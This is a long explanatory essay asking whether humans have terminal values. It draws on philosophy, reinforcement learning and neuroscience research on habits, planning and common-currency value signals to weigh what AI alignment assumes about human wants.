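# Do humans have terminal values? Motivation, the divided mind and the problem of specifying what people want

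## What is a terminal value, and what would it mean for a person to have one?

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something a person wants because it leads to something else they want. Philosophers, who also call terminal values final ends or intrinsic desires, have used the distinction since antiquity to ask what human life aims at. More recently, researchers have adopted it in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial systems do what people want. They often assume that people have terminal values and ask how a machine could learn them. That assumption needs a defence. Human choices come from habit, emotional reaction and deliberation, which can push in different directions, and it is an open question whether anything in such a mind counts as a terminal value.

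Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives an everyday example. A woman wants chocolate, so she puts her car keys in her pocket to drive to the supermarket and buy some. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, she takes the keys out again. She valued the keys that morning only as a means to get chocolate. It is harder to say whether the chocolate is itself a terminal value. Perhaps she wants the taste, or some comfort after a bad week, and would accept a substitute.

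### From Aristotle to AI alignment

Aristotle argued in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I* that such chains have to stop. Bridle-making serves riding, riding serves strategy, and strategy serves victory, but if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would never end and desire would be "empty and vain". He then divided ends into three grades. People choose wealth and flutes only for what they can get with them. They choose honour, pleasure and virtue for their own sake, since they would choose them even if nothing came of them, and also because they expect to be happier for having them. Happiness is the only end they never choose for the sake of anything else.

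Modern usage is looser than Aristotle's highest category, which covers only things wanted solely for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) defines an intrinsic desire as one that a person has at least partly for the thing's own sake. For example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. The child doing well is both a terminal and an instrumental value for him, and the terminal part is whatever would remain of his wish if he could count on sleeping soundly either way.

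The regress argument shows at most that each chain of reasons stops somewhere, not that all chains stop at the same place, and Aristotle himself left room for several final ends. David Hume made the argument again in the eighteenth century, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, with the example of a man who exercises for his health. The man wants health because sickness is painful, and he can give no reason why he hates pain. He may also want health so that he can work and earn money, which he wants for the pleasure it buys. His reasons for exercising can therefore end in two places, avoiding pain and getting pleasure. Hume's addition was the claim that where reasons run out, "human sentiment and affection" take over. On that view, a person's terminal values are a fact about how the person is made, and observation might reveal them.

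Psychologists use the same words for a different distinction. The encyclopedia article *Values Theory and Research* describes a survey by Milton Rokeach in which people rank "terminal values", such as freedom and salvation, and, on a separate list, "instrumental values", such as honesty and politeness. The first list contains states of the world and the second contains ways of behaving. This differs from the older distinction between ends and means, since someone can care about honesty for its own sake, or want peace because war is bad for business. Alignment writers use the older distinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is typical in defining terminal goals as ends in themselves. It adds that which goals count as terminal depends on one's philosophy, so a hedonist might list happiness and a deontologist might list acting by the moral law.

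### Where the term is clear

A terminal value is easiest to find in a simple machine. Yudkowsky describes a decision system with four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function (a rule giving every outcome a number), and a table of the probability of each outcome after each action. Suppose the system must decide whether to give penicillin to a woman with pneumonia. The outcome in which she lives has utility 1, and the one in which she dies has utility 0. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. For each action, the system multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results to get the expected utility. This is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 for withholding it, so the system gives the drug.

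In this system, we can identify the terminal value as the woman's survival, which is in the utility function. Penicillin is not in that function, and its worth depends entirely on the probability table. If the system came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would immediately stop favoring the drug, even though its utilities had not changed.

An outcome in this set-up is a complete state of affairs, so the patient's survival can count in an outcome's favour even when something else in it matters more. If curing her would somehow lead to a black hole swallowing the Earth, a sane decider would withhold the drug. This wouldn't show that her life had only conditional worth, because her survival can still count for something and be outweighed by the loss of the planet.

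People do not have a utility function that we can inspect. According to *terminal value*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this vocabulary developed, it is "not known" whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from instrumental ones. According to the same entry, people adopt different values at different times of life, these values often contradict one another, and people can only partly identify them by introspection. This caution seems to have been added later, since the revision log of *Terminal Value*, the same entry on the Alignment Forum, a sister site, includes a March 2014 edit meant to separate the theory of the subject from the facts.

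Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that a utility function could describe any creature in an open world. A shopper, for example, cares about price, safety, beauty and sustainability with no fixed rate of exchange between them, and too many variables interact for anyone to write down the complete function. This is a good argument that no one could write the function down, but a weaker one against terminal values, since a person could want several things for their own sake without having a formula for trading them off.

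### Reward, value estimate and utility function

LessWrong's contributors also write that the terminal value of an AI with a utility or reward function is to maximize that function. This conflates the AI's aim with the utility function that describes it, and both with reward, which is different again. The penicillin system aims to keep the patient alive, and its designer used a number to specify that aim, but the system does not aim to make the number large.

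In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, reward is the signal that strengthens whatever led to it. A value estimate is a learned prediction of how much future reward an option will bring. In the chocolate example, with the shop now restocked, the drive might yield a reward of −1, the queue −1 and eating the chocolate +10. (Most models count later rewards for less, which these sums ignore.) When the shopper joins the queue, the reward for queueing is −1 but the value estimate is 9, because the chocolate is still to come. At her front door, the value estimate is 8. If she learns there that the shop runs out half the time, the estimate drops to 3, although no reward has changed.

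Her utility function ranks whole outcomes. Suppose she gets home with one bar and a hungry son, and her utility function assigns 1 to him eating it, 0.6 to her eating it and 0 to it melting in the car. Eating it herself would bring a reward of 10, and watching him eat it would bring 4. If she gives it to him, she is pursuing the outcome she ranks highest even though it brings her less reward. A psychological hedonist, who holds that people ultimately seek only their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain, will answer that no real person works this way and that watching him must have been worth more than 10. The definitions don't settle whether this claim about people is true.

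*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that confusing reward with value estimates can do real damage. In its example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and want to stay healthy, in which case a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream. A common method of learning rewards from choices cannot distinguish these cases. It assumes that people judge a sequence of events only by the rewards within it, but people also consider what comes after. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their model of choice, the method learns people's value estimates and treats them as reward when people compare single steps.

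They show how bad this can get with a world of three places: a starting point with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the start and must wait a long time to move on. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the wait is about a hundred steps. The best policy is to keep making the circuit, which earns a little under 0.2 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives the stepping stone +1. Under that function, staying on the stone forever earns 1 per step, about five times as much as making the circuit, but under the person's real rewards it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. The theorem covers only this toy world, though they expect similar trouble wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and it is easy to stay at a step along the way.

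### Evolution, reinforcement and aims

People mistake one level of explanation for another when they say that what humans really want is to spread their genes or to get dopamine.

Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but animals are guided by stand-ins for that outcome rather than having it as a goal. Heylighen calls these stand-ins "vicarious selectors", a term he borrows from Donald Campbell. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it.

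*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a simulation that shows how far a reward can depart from the fitness it stands in for. An agent lived for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only the steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not itself add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and let the agent learn under each. Every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward also penalised thirst, and the most successful gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but −0.01 for being only hungry. So for the most successful agents, thirst was bad in its own right, even though fitness depended only on hunger. The agent still had to learn where the water was in its own grid, and it stored that knowledge in its value estimates.

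The best-known teaching signal in the brain comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reviews the idea that these cells signal the difference between the value an animal expected and the value it got. In the monkey experiments behind the idea, 55 to 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not change when a reward arrived as predicted. Later work in rats showed that activating such neurons with light makes the animals learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored, so the signal does cause learning. But many dopamine neurons behave differently, and in one region they project to, dopamine rises as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, which the standard model does not predict. Even where the model holds, the signal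 corrects a prediction, and that does not make the signal itself what the animal wants.

A person's aim can differ from both the evolutionary origin of a desire and what reinforces the behaviour. Selection favoured a sweet tooth because sugar provided energy, and sweetness reinforces the sipping of diet cola, but someone drinking it to lose weight is aiming at neither energy nor sweetness. The history of a want also doesn't settle whether it is now a means or an end. LessWrong's contributors list friendship, curiosity and love among the things that once served reproduction and have since become ends. A woman who would help her friend with nothing to gain from it is not using the friendship as a means to anything.

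### Five tests

A want has to meet several demands before it counts as a person's terminal value in the full sense that alignment writers need.

1. It does not derive from another value. The person would still want the thing if it led to nothing further.
2. It lasts over time. It need not always be on the person's mind: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes desires at work now from standing ones, like a wish for new skates that lies quiet for weeks. Aristotle's man who identifies happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor is a doubtful case.
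3. It holds across contexts. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, builds this into his definition of a value, so that security and independence qualify while thirst and a liking for blue ties do not.
4. It guides action, by way of the person's beliefs about what would bring the thing about. A nervous tennis player who thinks a certain serve will make him double fault may serve exactly that way, and he does not want the fault.
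5. It belongs to the person and not merely to a part. A man woken by a drunk in the street may have an urge to yell and also a wish not to act on it, and it is not obvious that both are equally his.

The definition of a terminal value directly requires only that it not be derived from another value. A sudden wish to hum a tune may meet that requirement, because it serves no further purpose, and still be gone in a minute. The other requirements come from what people expect of the word "value", especially people who hope to build something that will serve a value for years.

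"Humans have no terminal values" can mean different things. It can mean that every want depends on some other want, perhaps in a circle, which the regress argument does not rule out. It can mean that people have ends but keep changing them, or that they form their ends anew in each situation. It can also mean that the values people profess do not motivate them, or that the ends are real but belong to subsystems, not to any agent above them. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, a convert who gives up one faith for another has changed ends, but may have held each of them for its own sake.

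The reasons given on LessWrong divide in the same way. The fact that people's values change over a lifetime counts against permanence. Contradictions between a person's values are a problem for anyone who wants to fit a single utility function to them, but two ends can conflict without either being a means. Poor introspection doesn't make a value fail any of the tests. Yudkowsky calls the search for one's own values "cognitive archaeology" and expects it to go wrong often, but a person could hold one end for a lifetime and be mistaken about what it was.

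## What subsystems drive human choice, and how firm is the evidence for them?

The idea that ends belong to subsystems is only worth considering if people have subsystems that an experimenter can tell apart. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) reports wide agreement among researchers that the brain has several ways of selecting an action, including planning from a model of the world, learning from reward without such a model, and Pavlovian reactions. These are all methods of choosing. Showing that any of them has goals of its own takes further evidence, which is much thinner.

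### How each subsystem selects an action

A Pavlovian reaction is an evolved response to a particular kind of event, such as approaching food or freezing at a threat. Animals can also learn to react to cues that have come before such events, as when a dog drools at the sound of a tin opener. The reaction does not depend on whether it has helped the animal before.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested what happens when such a response stops working. He put 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, one at a time in a runway where the food cup moved whenever they did. For half of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so each step towards the food left the chick one step farther from it, and walking away brought the cup closer. For the other half, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so a chick could still reach it by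 walking towards it, though slowly.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute per trial. In the reversed runway, chicks reached the food on 35% of trials when only the cup moved, and on 22% when everything they could see moved with it. The other chicks reached the food on 99% and 94% of trials, respectively. When Hershberger switched off the apparatus at the end, the chicks from the reversed runway reached the cup on nearly every trial.

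*Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* gives the usual interpretation, in which the chicks had to overcome a Pavlovian pull towards food before they could learn the response that would get it. Hershberger instead thought that an approaching chick controls what it sees, and that its legs automatically do whatever normally makes the cup loom larger. In the reversed runway, that correction made the error worse. On both accounts, an automatic response defeats the goal it normally serves. One chick in the harder condition still learned to sidestep along the wall while watching a piece of glitter tape above the cup, and it reached the food on 54 of its last 60 trials. If it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away like the others.

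On the standard account, habits come from trial and error. The learner keeps a value estimate for each action in each situation. After acting, it compares the reward with the estimate and moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward. If the estimate for pressing a button is 0.5, the reward is 1, and the learner corrects a fifth of the error each time, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Next time, the learner favours the action with the highest estimate. Researchers call this method model-free because the learner stores no record of what each action leads to. On a rival account, habit learning does not use reward, and an animal simply tends to repeat what it has often done.

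The deliberative system uses the model-based method. It stores the likely outcomes of each action, looks up how good each outcome would be now, and calculates the action's expected value, much as the penicillin system does. This takes time and effort, but it lets a person change course immediately. If a woman's office moves across town and she plans her journey, she goes to the new building on the first morning. With only a model-free habit, she would keep going to the old one until enough wasted trips had lowered the estimated value of going there.

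### Habits and devaluation

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard test for habit, in which experimenters reduce the value of a reward. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter lets the rat eat its fill of pellets or pairs them with a drug that causes nausea. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets, so it can't learn during the test that pressing leads to something it no longer wants. If it presses less than before, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now less appealing.

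In a 1982 experiment by Christopher Adams, rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the food pellets had made them ill, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing. Damage to different parts of the rat brain can also disrupt either goal-directed control or habit while sparing the other, which is some of the best evidence that the two are separate.

Habits have been harder to train in people. Before 2018, only one experiment had shown the effect of long training in humans. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found that after three days of pressing keys for snacks, people kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day of training pressed less. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the same effect and failed each time.

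In their first experiment, 74 students learned to press a pedal to prevent a mild shock to the wrist. Some practised each signal twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. On average, responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, and those for the other wrist by only 2%, with no reliable difference between the two practice groups. A version with loud noises and up to 96 trials per signal gave no sign that the most practised people were the least flexible. In another task, 43 people collected coins until a pretend stock market crash made some of the coins worthless. They ignored signals they had seen 160 times just as well as those they had seen 32 times.

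The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's design with 115 people in New York and Amsterdam. In New York, the three-day group pressed an average of 8,642 times in training, compared with 1,897 for the one-day group. Both groups cut back on the unwanted snack about equally.

These failures don't show that people lack habits. Participants in all five experiments made some responses for things they no longer wanted, and healthy adults may form habits but override them when they are paying attention. De Wit and colleagues suggest that Tricomi's participants may have found overriding them harder because they were lying in a noisy scanner. The training may also have been too short. In a diary study they cite, everyday habits took an average of 66 days to form, with a range from 18 to 254. In a field experiment, people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn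 there, but not in a meeting room.

A more basic difficulty is that someone who keeps responding for a reward that has lost its value may have a strong habit or may be bad at planning, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder do worse than healthy people on such tests, and researchers first attributed this to excessive habit. But in one study, patients who knew less about which response led to which outcome made more errors, which suggests a problem with planning.

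Newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile game in which longer training made people less sensitive to a reward's loss of value. The most engaged players, however, were more likely to stay flexible, even though they got more training and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* presents a task that brings out inflexible responses in about an hour, but researchers had to exclude about half of the participants from its first version, and nobody has yet checked the task against people's habits in daily life. So experimenters can get people to act without regard to the outcome, but they can't depend on repetition alone to do it.

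### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a game in which habit and planning lead to different choices. Each round, the player first picks one of two symbols, A or B. A leads to one screen (say pink) 70% of the time, and B leads to another (say blue) 70% of the time; otherwise, the player lands on the other screen. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own slowly drifting chance of paying out money.

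Suppose every estimate starts at 0.5 and a player corrects a fifth of each error. The player picks A, lands on the blue screen by a fluke, and wins. A model-free player credits the win to A, whose estimate rises to 0.6 while B's stays at 0.5, and so picks A again. A planner credits the win to the symbol on the blue screen, whose estimate rises to 0.6. B usually leads to that screen, so the planner values B at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57 and A at 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.53, and switches to B.

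The 17 players in the experiment each played 201 rounds and used both methods. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but how much more depended on whether they had reached the screen by the usual route. When Daw and colleagues fitted a formula that mixed the two methods, the median player's weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

They also scanned the players' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, which receives many dopamine fibres, followed a blend of the two methods, whereas the usual theory predicted that it would follow the model-free prediction error alone. The blend was weighted more towards planning in people whose choices relied more on planning. So the best-known evidence for two methods in humans also counts against the idea that each method has its own separate part of the brain.

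The 61% may also not have been model-free at all. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) simulated players that only planned but misunderstood how the game worked. One kind learned a lot from a win by the usual route and only a little from a win by an unusual one, so it had a strong tendency to repeat its choice after the first and a weak tendency to switch after the second. On average, winning made it more likely to repeat a choice, which analysts treat as the mark of model-free learning, and the standard formula classed it as a mixture of planning and model-free learning.

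Feher da Silva and Hare then ran the game with 45 people and a better explanation. Players travelled by magic carpet in one version and by spaceship in the other, and the story gave a reason why a journey sometimes ended in the wrong place. The odds were the same as in the original. The median weight on planning was 0.76 in one version and 0.79 in the other, about twice the original figure. In *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, the preprint of a paper published in 2020, they conclude that people form many different models of the task, some of them wrong, and that the labels "model-based" and "model-free" are not enough to describe this variety.

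Other findings cast doubt on this conclusion. When other researchers gave the magic carpet instructions to 59 people, they again found a mixture of the two methods, and excluding the few who failed a quiz on the rules made little difference. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Snorasson (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant*, began with players who had no explanation of the structure. At first these players tended to repeat whatever choice had just been rewarded, and only a minority learned to plan with experience. Explaining the structure then greatly increased planning.

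People probably have something like a model-free method and rely on it most when they don't understand their situation. But the 61% is weak evidence of how much they use it in ordinary life. Planning earned players hardly anything extra in the original game, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out, so they had little reason to plan.

It is also unclear whether a model-free score measures habit. De Wit and colleagues describe two studies in which people who planned more in the two-step task adjusted better to a devalued reward, as expected, but model-free scores were unrelated to this adjustment. In the mobile game, model-free learning was even associated with flexible behaviour. These results are less surprising if habits come from repetition rather than learned value estimates, but they mean that the field's two main tests do not measure the same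 subsystem.

### Choosing between now and later

Many people would instead distinguish an emotional system that favours immediate rewards from a deliberative one that can wait. Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen looked for that division in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004). People in a scanner chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum up to six weeks later, with amounts from $5 to $40. A group of regions that included the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex was more active when one of the sums was available that same day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and relatively more active when people chose to wait.

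McClure and colleagues matched the two groups of regions to two terms in an economic formula. In the formula, a reward loses a little of its value for each week of delay, and any delayed reward takes an extra one-off cut. Suppose the weekly loss is 1% and the one-off cut is 30%. Then $25 in two weeks is worth 25 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.7, or about $17, so the person takes $20 today instead. If both payments are a year further off, both take the cut and the person prefers the $25. On this theory, the impatient system affects the choice only when a reward is available now.

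Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested the idea differently in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (2007). On every trial, they offered people a choice between $20 immediately and a larger sum six hours to 180 days later. Since the immediate offer never changed, differences in brain activity between trials had to come from the delayed offer. Activity in the supposedly impatient regions followed how much the delayed sum was worth to each person, judging by their choices. It fell more steeply with delay in impatient people than in patient ones.

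This is hard to reconcile with an emotional system that responds only to immediate rewards. It also suggests a simpler explanation of the 2004 result, that people value immediate money more and so it produces a bigger response in regions that track value. A single system can explain even the change of mind. If a person divides each sum by 1 + 0.02 × the delay in days, $25 in two weeks is worth $19.53, less than $20 today. When both are delayed by a year, the $25 is worth more, at $2.91 against $2.41 for the $20.

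There is still good evidence that self-control involves more than assessing the options. Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose the immediate reward more often, although their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change. That fits a brain in which one process assesses the options and another helps people act on the assessment, which differs from a division between a hot self and a cold one.

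### The case against "two systems"

David Melnikoff and John Bargh made the broadest attack on dual-process theories in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). These theories sort mental processes into two types. One is effortless, unconscious, unintended and uncontrollable, and the other is the opposite on every count. If the theories are right, nearly all processes should fall into two of the sixteen possible combinations of these four features. Melnikoff and Bargh found no good evidence that they do, and exceptions are easy to think of. For example, a practised typist intends to write each word but pays no attention to her fingers, and an anxious man is conscious of a worry that he did not choose and cannot stop.

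Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had already proposed a more modest theory in 2013. They defined the second type of process by its use of working memory, the limited store in which people hold what they are thinking about, and treated features such as speed as only typical of it. This definition avoids most of the counterexamples. It also makes the two types much less like two characters, since we can't infer what a process is for from whether it uses working memory.

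Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn raise similar doubts about the distinction between model-free and model-based learning in *Beyond Dichotomies in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For both methods, the brain must divide the world into situations and treat some events as rewards, and it may use the same attention and memory to do so. Other processes can also be mistaken for one of the two. For example, someone may press a button again because they remember that it just won, and an analysis with only two categories may count this as model-free learning.

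We also can't assume that the various pairs describe the same division, with habit, emotion and automatic thought all being names for one thing. A person could form habits quickly but be slow to get angry, for example. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* notes that the brain areas proposed for habit and planning can resemble those proposed for automatic and controlled processing, but that researchers have studied the two pairs with different tasks.

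### A learner and a source of rewards

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, divides the brain along another line in *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* (2022). His "Learning Subsystem" includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. He thinks it starts life with powerful ways of learning but no useful knowledge. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits that the genome largely specifies. It produces innate reactions and also supplies the learner with reward signals. (In earlier posts, Byrnes described this roughly as cortex against subcortex, but several of the learning regions lie below the cortex.)

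In a fear of spiders, for example, an old visual circuit in the brainstem responds to a small, dark, scuttling shape by setting off an alarm. The learner receives the alarm along with a detailed picture of a spider in a cellar, and it comes to predict alarm from spiders and perhaps from cellars. The person can then plan to avoid the cellar. The learner also influences the innate circuits, which get information about debts or job offers only from it, so a person can become frightened just by imagining a letter from the bank.

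In this scheme, the learning part of the brain produces both habits and plans. A woman's craving for a cigarette and her resolution to quit both depend on things she has learned, and both get their force from reward signals, so her struggle isn't a fight between the two parts of her brain. The scheme also separates the question of how a person picks an action from the question of where the standard for a good result comes from, which dual-process theories tend to treat as one. The steering part can respond to pain or sweetness, but Byrnes doubts that it could contain a concept like fairness, which has to be learned.

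The scheme is a synthesis of existing neuroscience, and no experiment has tested it as a whole. Its weakest point is probably the claim that the cortex starts with no knowledge. Many developmental psychologists think infants are born with some understanding of objects and other people, and Byrnes has to explain the evidence for this by very early learning or by circuits in the brainstem. The narrower claim that innate circuits help determine what counts as a reward is much better supported. Hunger and thirst depend on cells in the hypothalamus, and babies dislike pain without being taught to.

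### Methods without rival goals

Researchers studying how separate the systems are have recently turned to what makes a person use one or the other. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested whether people can learn which method suits their surroundings, and concluded that the demands of the environment guide the balance between model-based and model-free control. Sripada reviews evidence that people plan more when accuracy earns a larger reward, but only if planning improves their accuracy. Someone who adjusts in this way could be using both methods to pursue the same ends.

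The evidence for several ways of selecting actions is strong because it comes from different species and from methods with different weaknesses. A brain lesion in a rat and a reversed runway for chicks could not both mislead us in the same way. Showing that people have two selves with rival goals would take much more evidence. Each self would have to want something and adjust its behaviour to get it, which a habit, almost by definition, does not do. Adams's overtrained rats pressed just as they had before when the pellets were made bad, so their habit was not pursuing pellets. When two goals do conflict, both may come from the deliberative system. For example, a man on a diet can plan a trip to the bakery as carefully as he plans his meals.

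## Does the brain weigh everything on one common scale?

People may settle conflicts between their goals by appealing to a single deeper goal. In a 2019 essay on human values, the AI safety writer Alexey Turchin claimed that people do not have just one terminal value unless they are mentally ill. Teo Ajantaival objected in the comments that a mind can weigh two terminal values against each other only by measuring both along some shared dimension, as a pair of scales compares two objects by their mass. Ajantaival concluded that either one value translates into the other, or both serve some third thing, which is the real terminal value. Ajantaival claimed to care terminally only about suffering.

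Kaj Sotala, who models the mind as a collection of subagents, replied by describing a mind that never weighs anything. It normally wants games, but it wants food when its blood sugar is low, wants to run away when it is in danger, and wants to freeze when both are true. Evolution may have favoured these rules because they helped on average, but the mind is not trying to maximise survival or anything else. Sotala compared this to a government, where the outcome of a dispute can depend on parliamentary procedure rather than on any value both sides share.

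Sotala's example shows that a mind can settle conflicts without a common scale, at least when it faces few of them. With ten such on-off conditions, it would need a rule for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and many more if it had to distinguish slight hunger from starvation. A mind that added up the conditions on one scale would need only ten weights. Sripada calls a version of this the "How else?" argument: without a scale, a brain would struggle to store the trade-offs between even two goods, or to revise them when one of the goods changed. This is a reason to expect a scale in animals that face many kinds of choice, though they could still use simple rules for some choices.

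Ajantaival's argument has a different problem, which is that a scale of comparison need not be something anyone wants. Suppose a mother has one free evening and must choose between her son's concert and her daughter's match, and she decides that the concert matters more this time. How much each event matters to her is a fact about how strongly she cares, not a third thing she hopes to get more of by going. Even if she consistently valued one concert as much as two matches, she would still want to be at each event if it led to nothing further, which is the test for a terminal value.

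The lack of a steady exchange rate also doesn't show that people have several terminal values. In *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, Edmonds describes chess players who judge a position by their number of pieces, their control of the central squares and the time left on the clock. How much of one they would give up for another varies with the position and the opponent. Edmonds concludes that the trade-off results from the decision rather than motivating it. That may be right, but these players still have one overriding goal, which is to win.

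Edmonds is more persuasive against people who infer a single scale just from the fact that someone made a choice. If a man who wants both love and money takes a job that ends his relationship, an economist can say the job had more utility for him. But this only redescribes the choice unless it helps predict what he will do in other situations.

### Exchange rates between unlike goods

Researchers looking for a common scale in the brain call an option's position on that scale its "value", a much narrower sense of the word than in "a person's values". To count as a common currency, the scale must represent how much better one option is than another. A brain that registered only that an orange was better than an apple would have a ranking but not a currency.

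Some of the evidence comes from brain scans. Sripada reviews studies in which activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, rose with the expected value of what people saw, including food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes. The activity also predicted the rates at which people traded some of these goods for others. Kable and Glimcher's result on delayed money fits this pattern. *Can we have a second helping?*, a preregistered 2022 replication, found that ventromedial activity followed the value people gave foods when choosing, whether or not they were exercising self-control.

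Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, offered monkeys mixtures of drinks and recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. One monkey was equally likely to choose 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice or 0.3 ml of blackcurrant with 0.3 ml of grape, so it was willing to give up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant for 0.3 ml of grape. The researchers repeated this with other amounts and drew curves through the mixtures that a monkey liked equally.

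Of 325 neurons active in the task, 139 responded alike to mixtures on the same curve and differently to mixtures on a better one. This held even when the better mixture contained less of one of the juices, so these neurons could not have been tracking the amount of a single juice. In a later experiment, *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021) found that the responses also changed with the monkeys' preferences as the monkeys tired of one reward faster than the other. *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (Seak, Volkmann and colleagues, 2021) found similar signals in brain scans of people choosing between mixtures of two milkshakes.

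To show that such signals affect choices, researchers have to interfere with them. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's group at Washington University did this in 2020 experiments with monkeys that saw two offers of juice one after the other. A low current in the orbitofrontal cortex raised the value of individual offers and biased the monkeys' choices predictably. A much stronger current of 125 microamps made their choices more erratic when applied during the second offer, but a current that strong can also disturb nerve fibres that pass nearby.

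In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) therefore used currents of only 5 to 15 microamps. Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B. Offered one drop of A or five of B, it will usually take B. When the weak current was on during the second offer, the break-even ratio stayed about the same, but the monkeys more often took the offer they would normally have refused. The same current during the first offer did not have this effect. Since the monkeys could compare the offers only after seeing both, Ballesta and colleagues concluded that the current had disrupted the comparison and left the values intact. The monkeys did not respond more slowly, make more errors or default to choosing the same side.

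This is good evidence that the region helps monkeys compare juices. Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that the same circuit probably also serves people choosing a career or a spouse, but a study of two monkeys choosing between juices is weak evidence for that.

Experiments on rodents conflict over whether these choices depend on the orbitofrontal cortex. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose between different numbers of flavoured food pellets. Switching off the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex changed the average exchange rate between flavours by only 0.3%, and the group had earlier found no effect from switching off the lateral part. But when Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off the lateral part in mice, the animals'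 exchange rates between juices shifted erratically. Gardner and colleagues suspect that rats have other circuits that can do the same job. Their rats did behave as if they had a common scale for pellets, since their preferences were stable and consistent from one pair of flavours to the next.

### What does the signal measure?

In nearly all of these experiments, the subject's task was to choose the best option. Brain activity that rose with an option's value might therefore have reflected either how rewarding the option was or how well it suited the task. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the two by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option. In each of two studies, 30 people rated consumer goods and then chose among them in sets of four. They picked the best item faster when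 the whole set was attractive, and the worst item faster when the whole set was unattractive.

In the scanner, the supposed value regions were more active when the chosen item suited the instruction much better than the others did. So when people were looking for the worst item, choosing one that was much worse than the others produced a stronger response. These regions also responded to the overall attractiveness of the set, whatever the instruction, so reward still had some effect.

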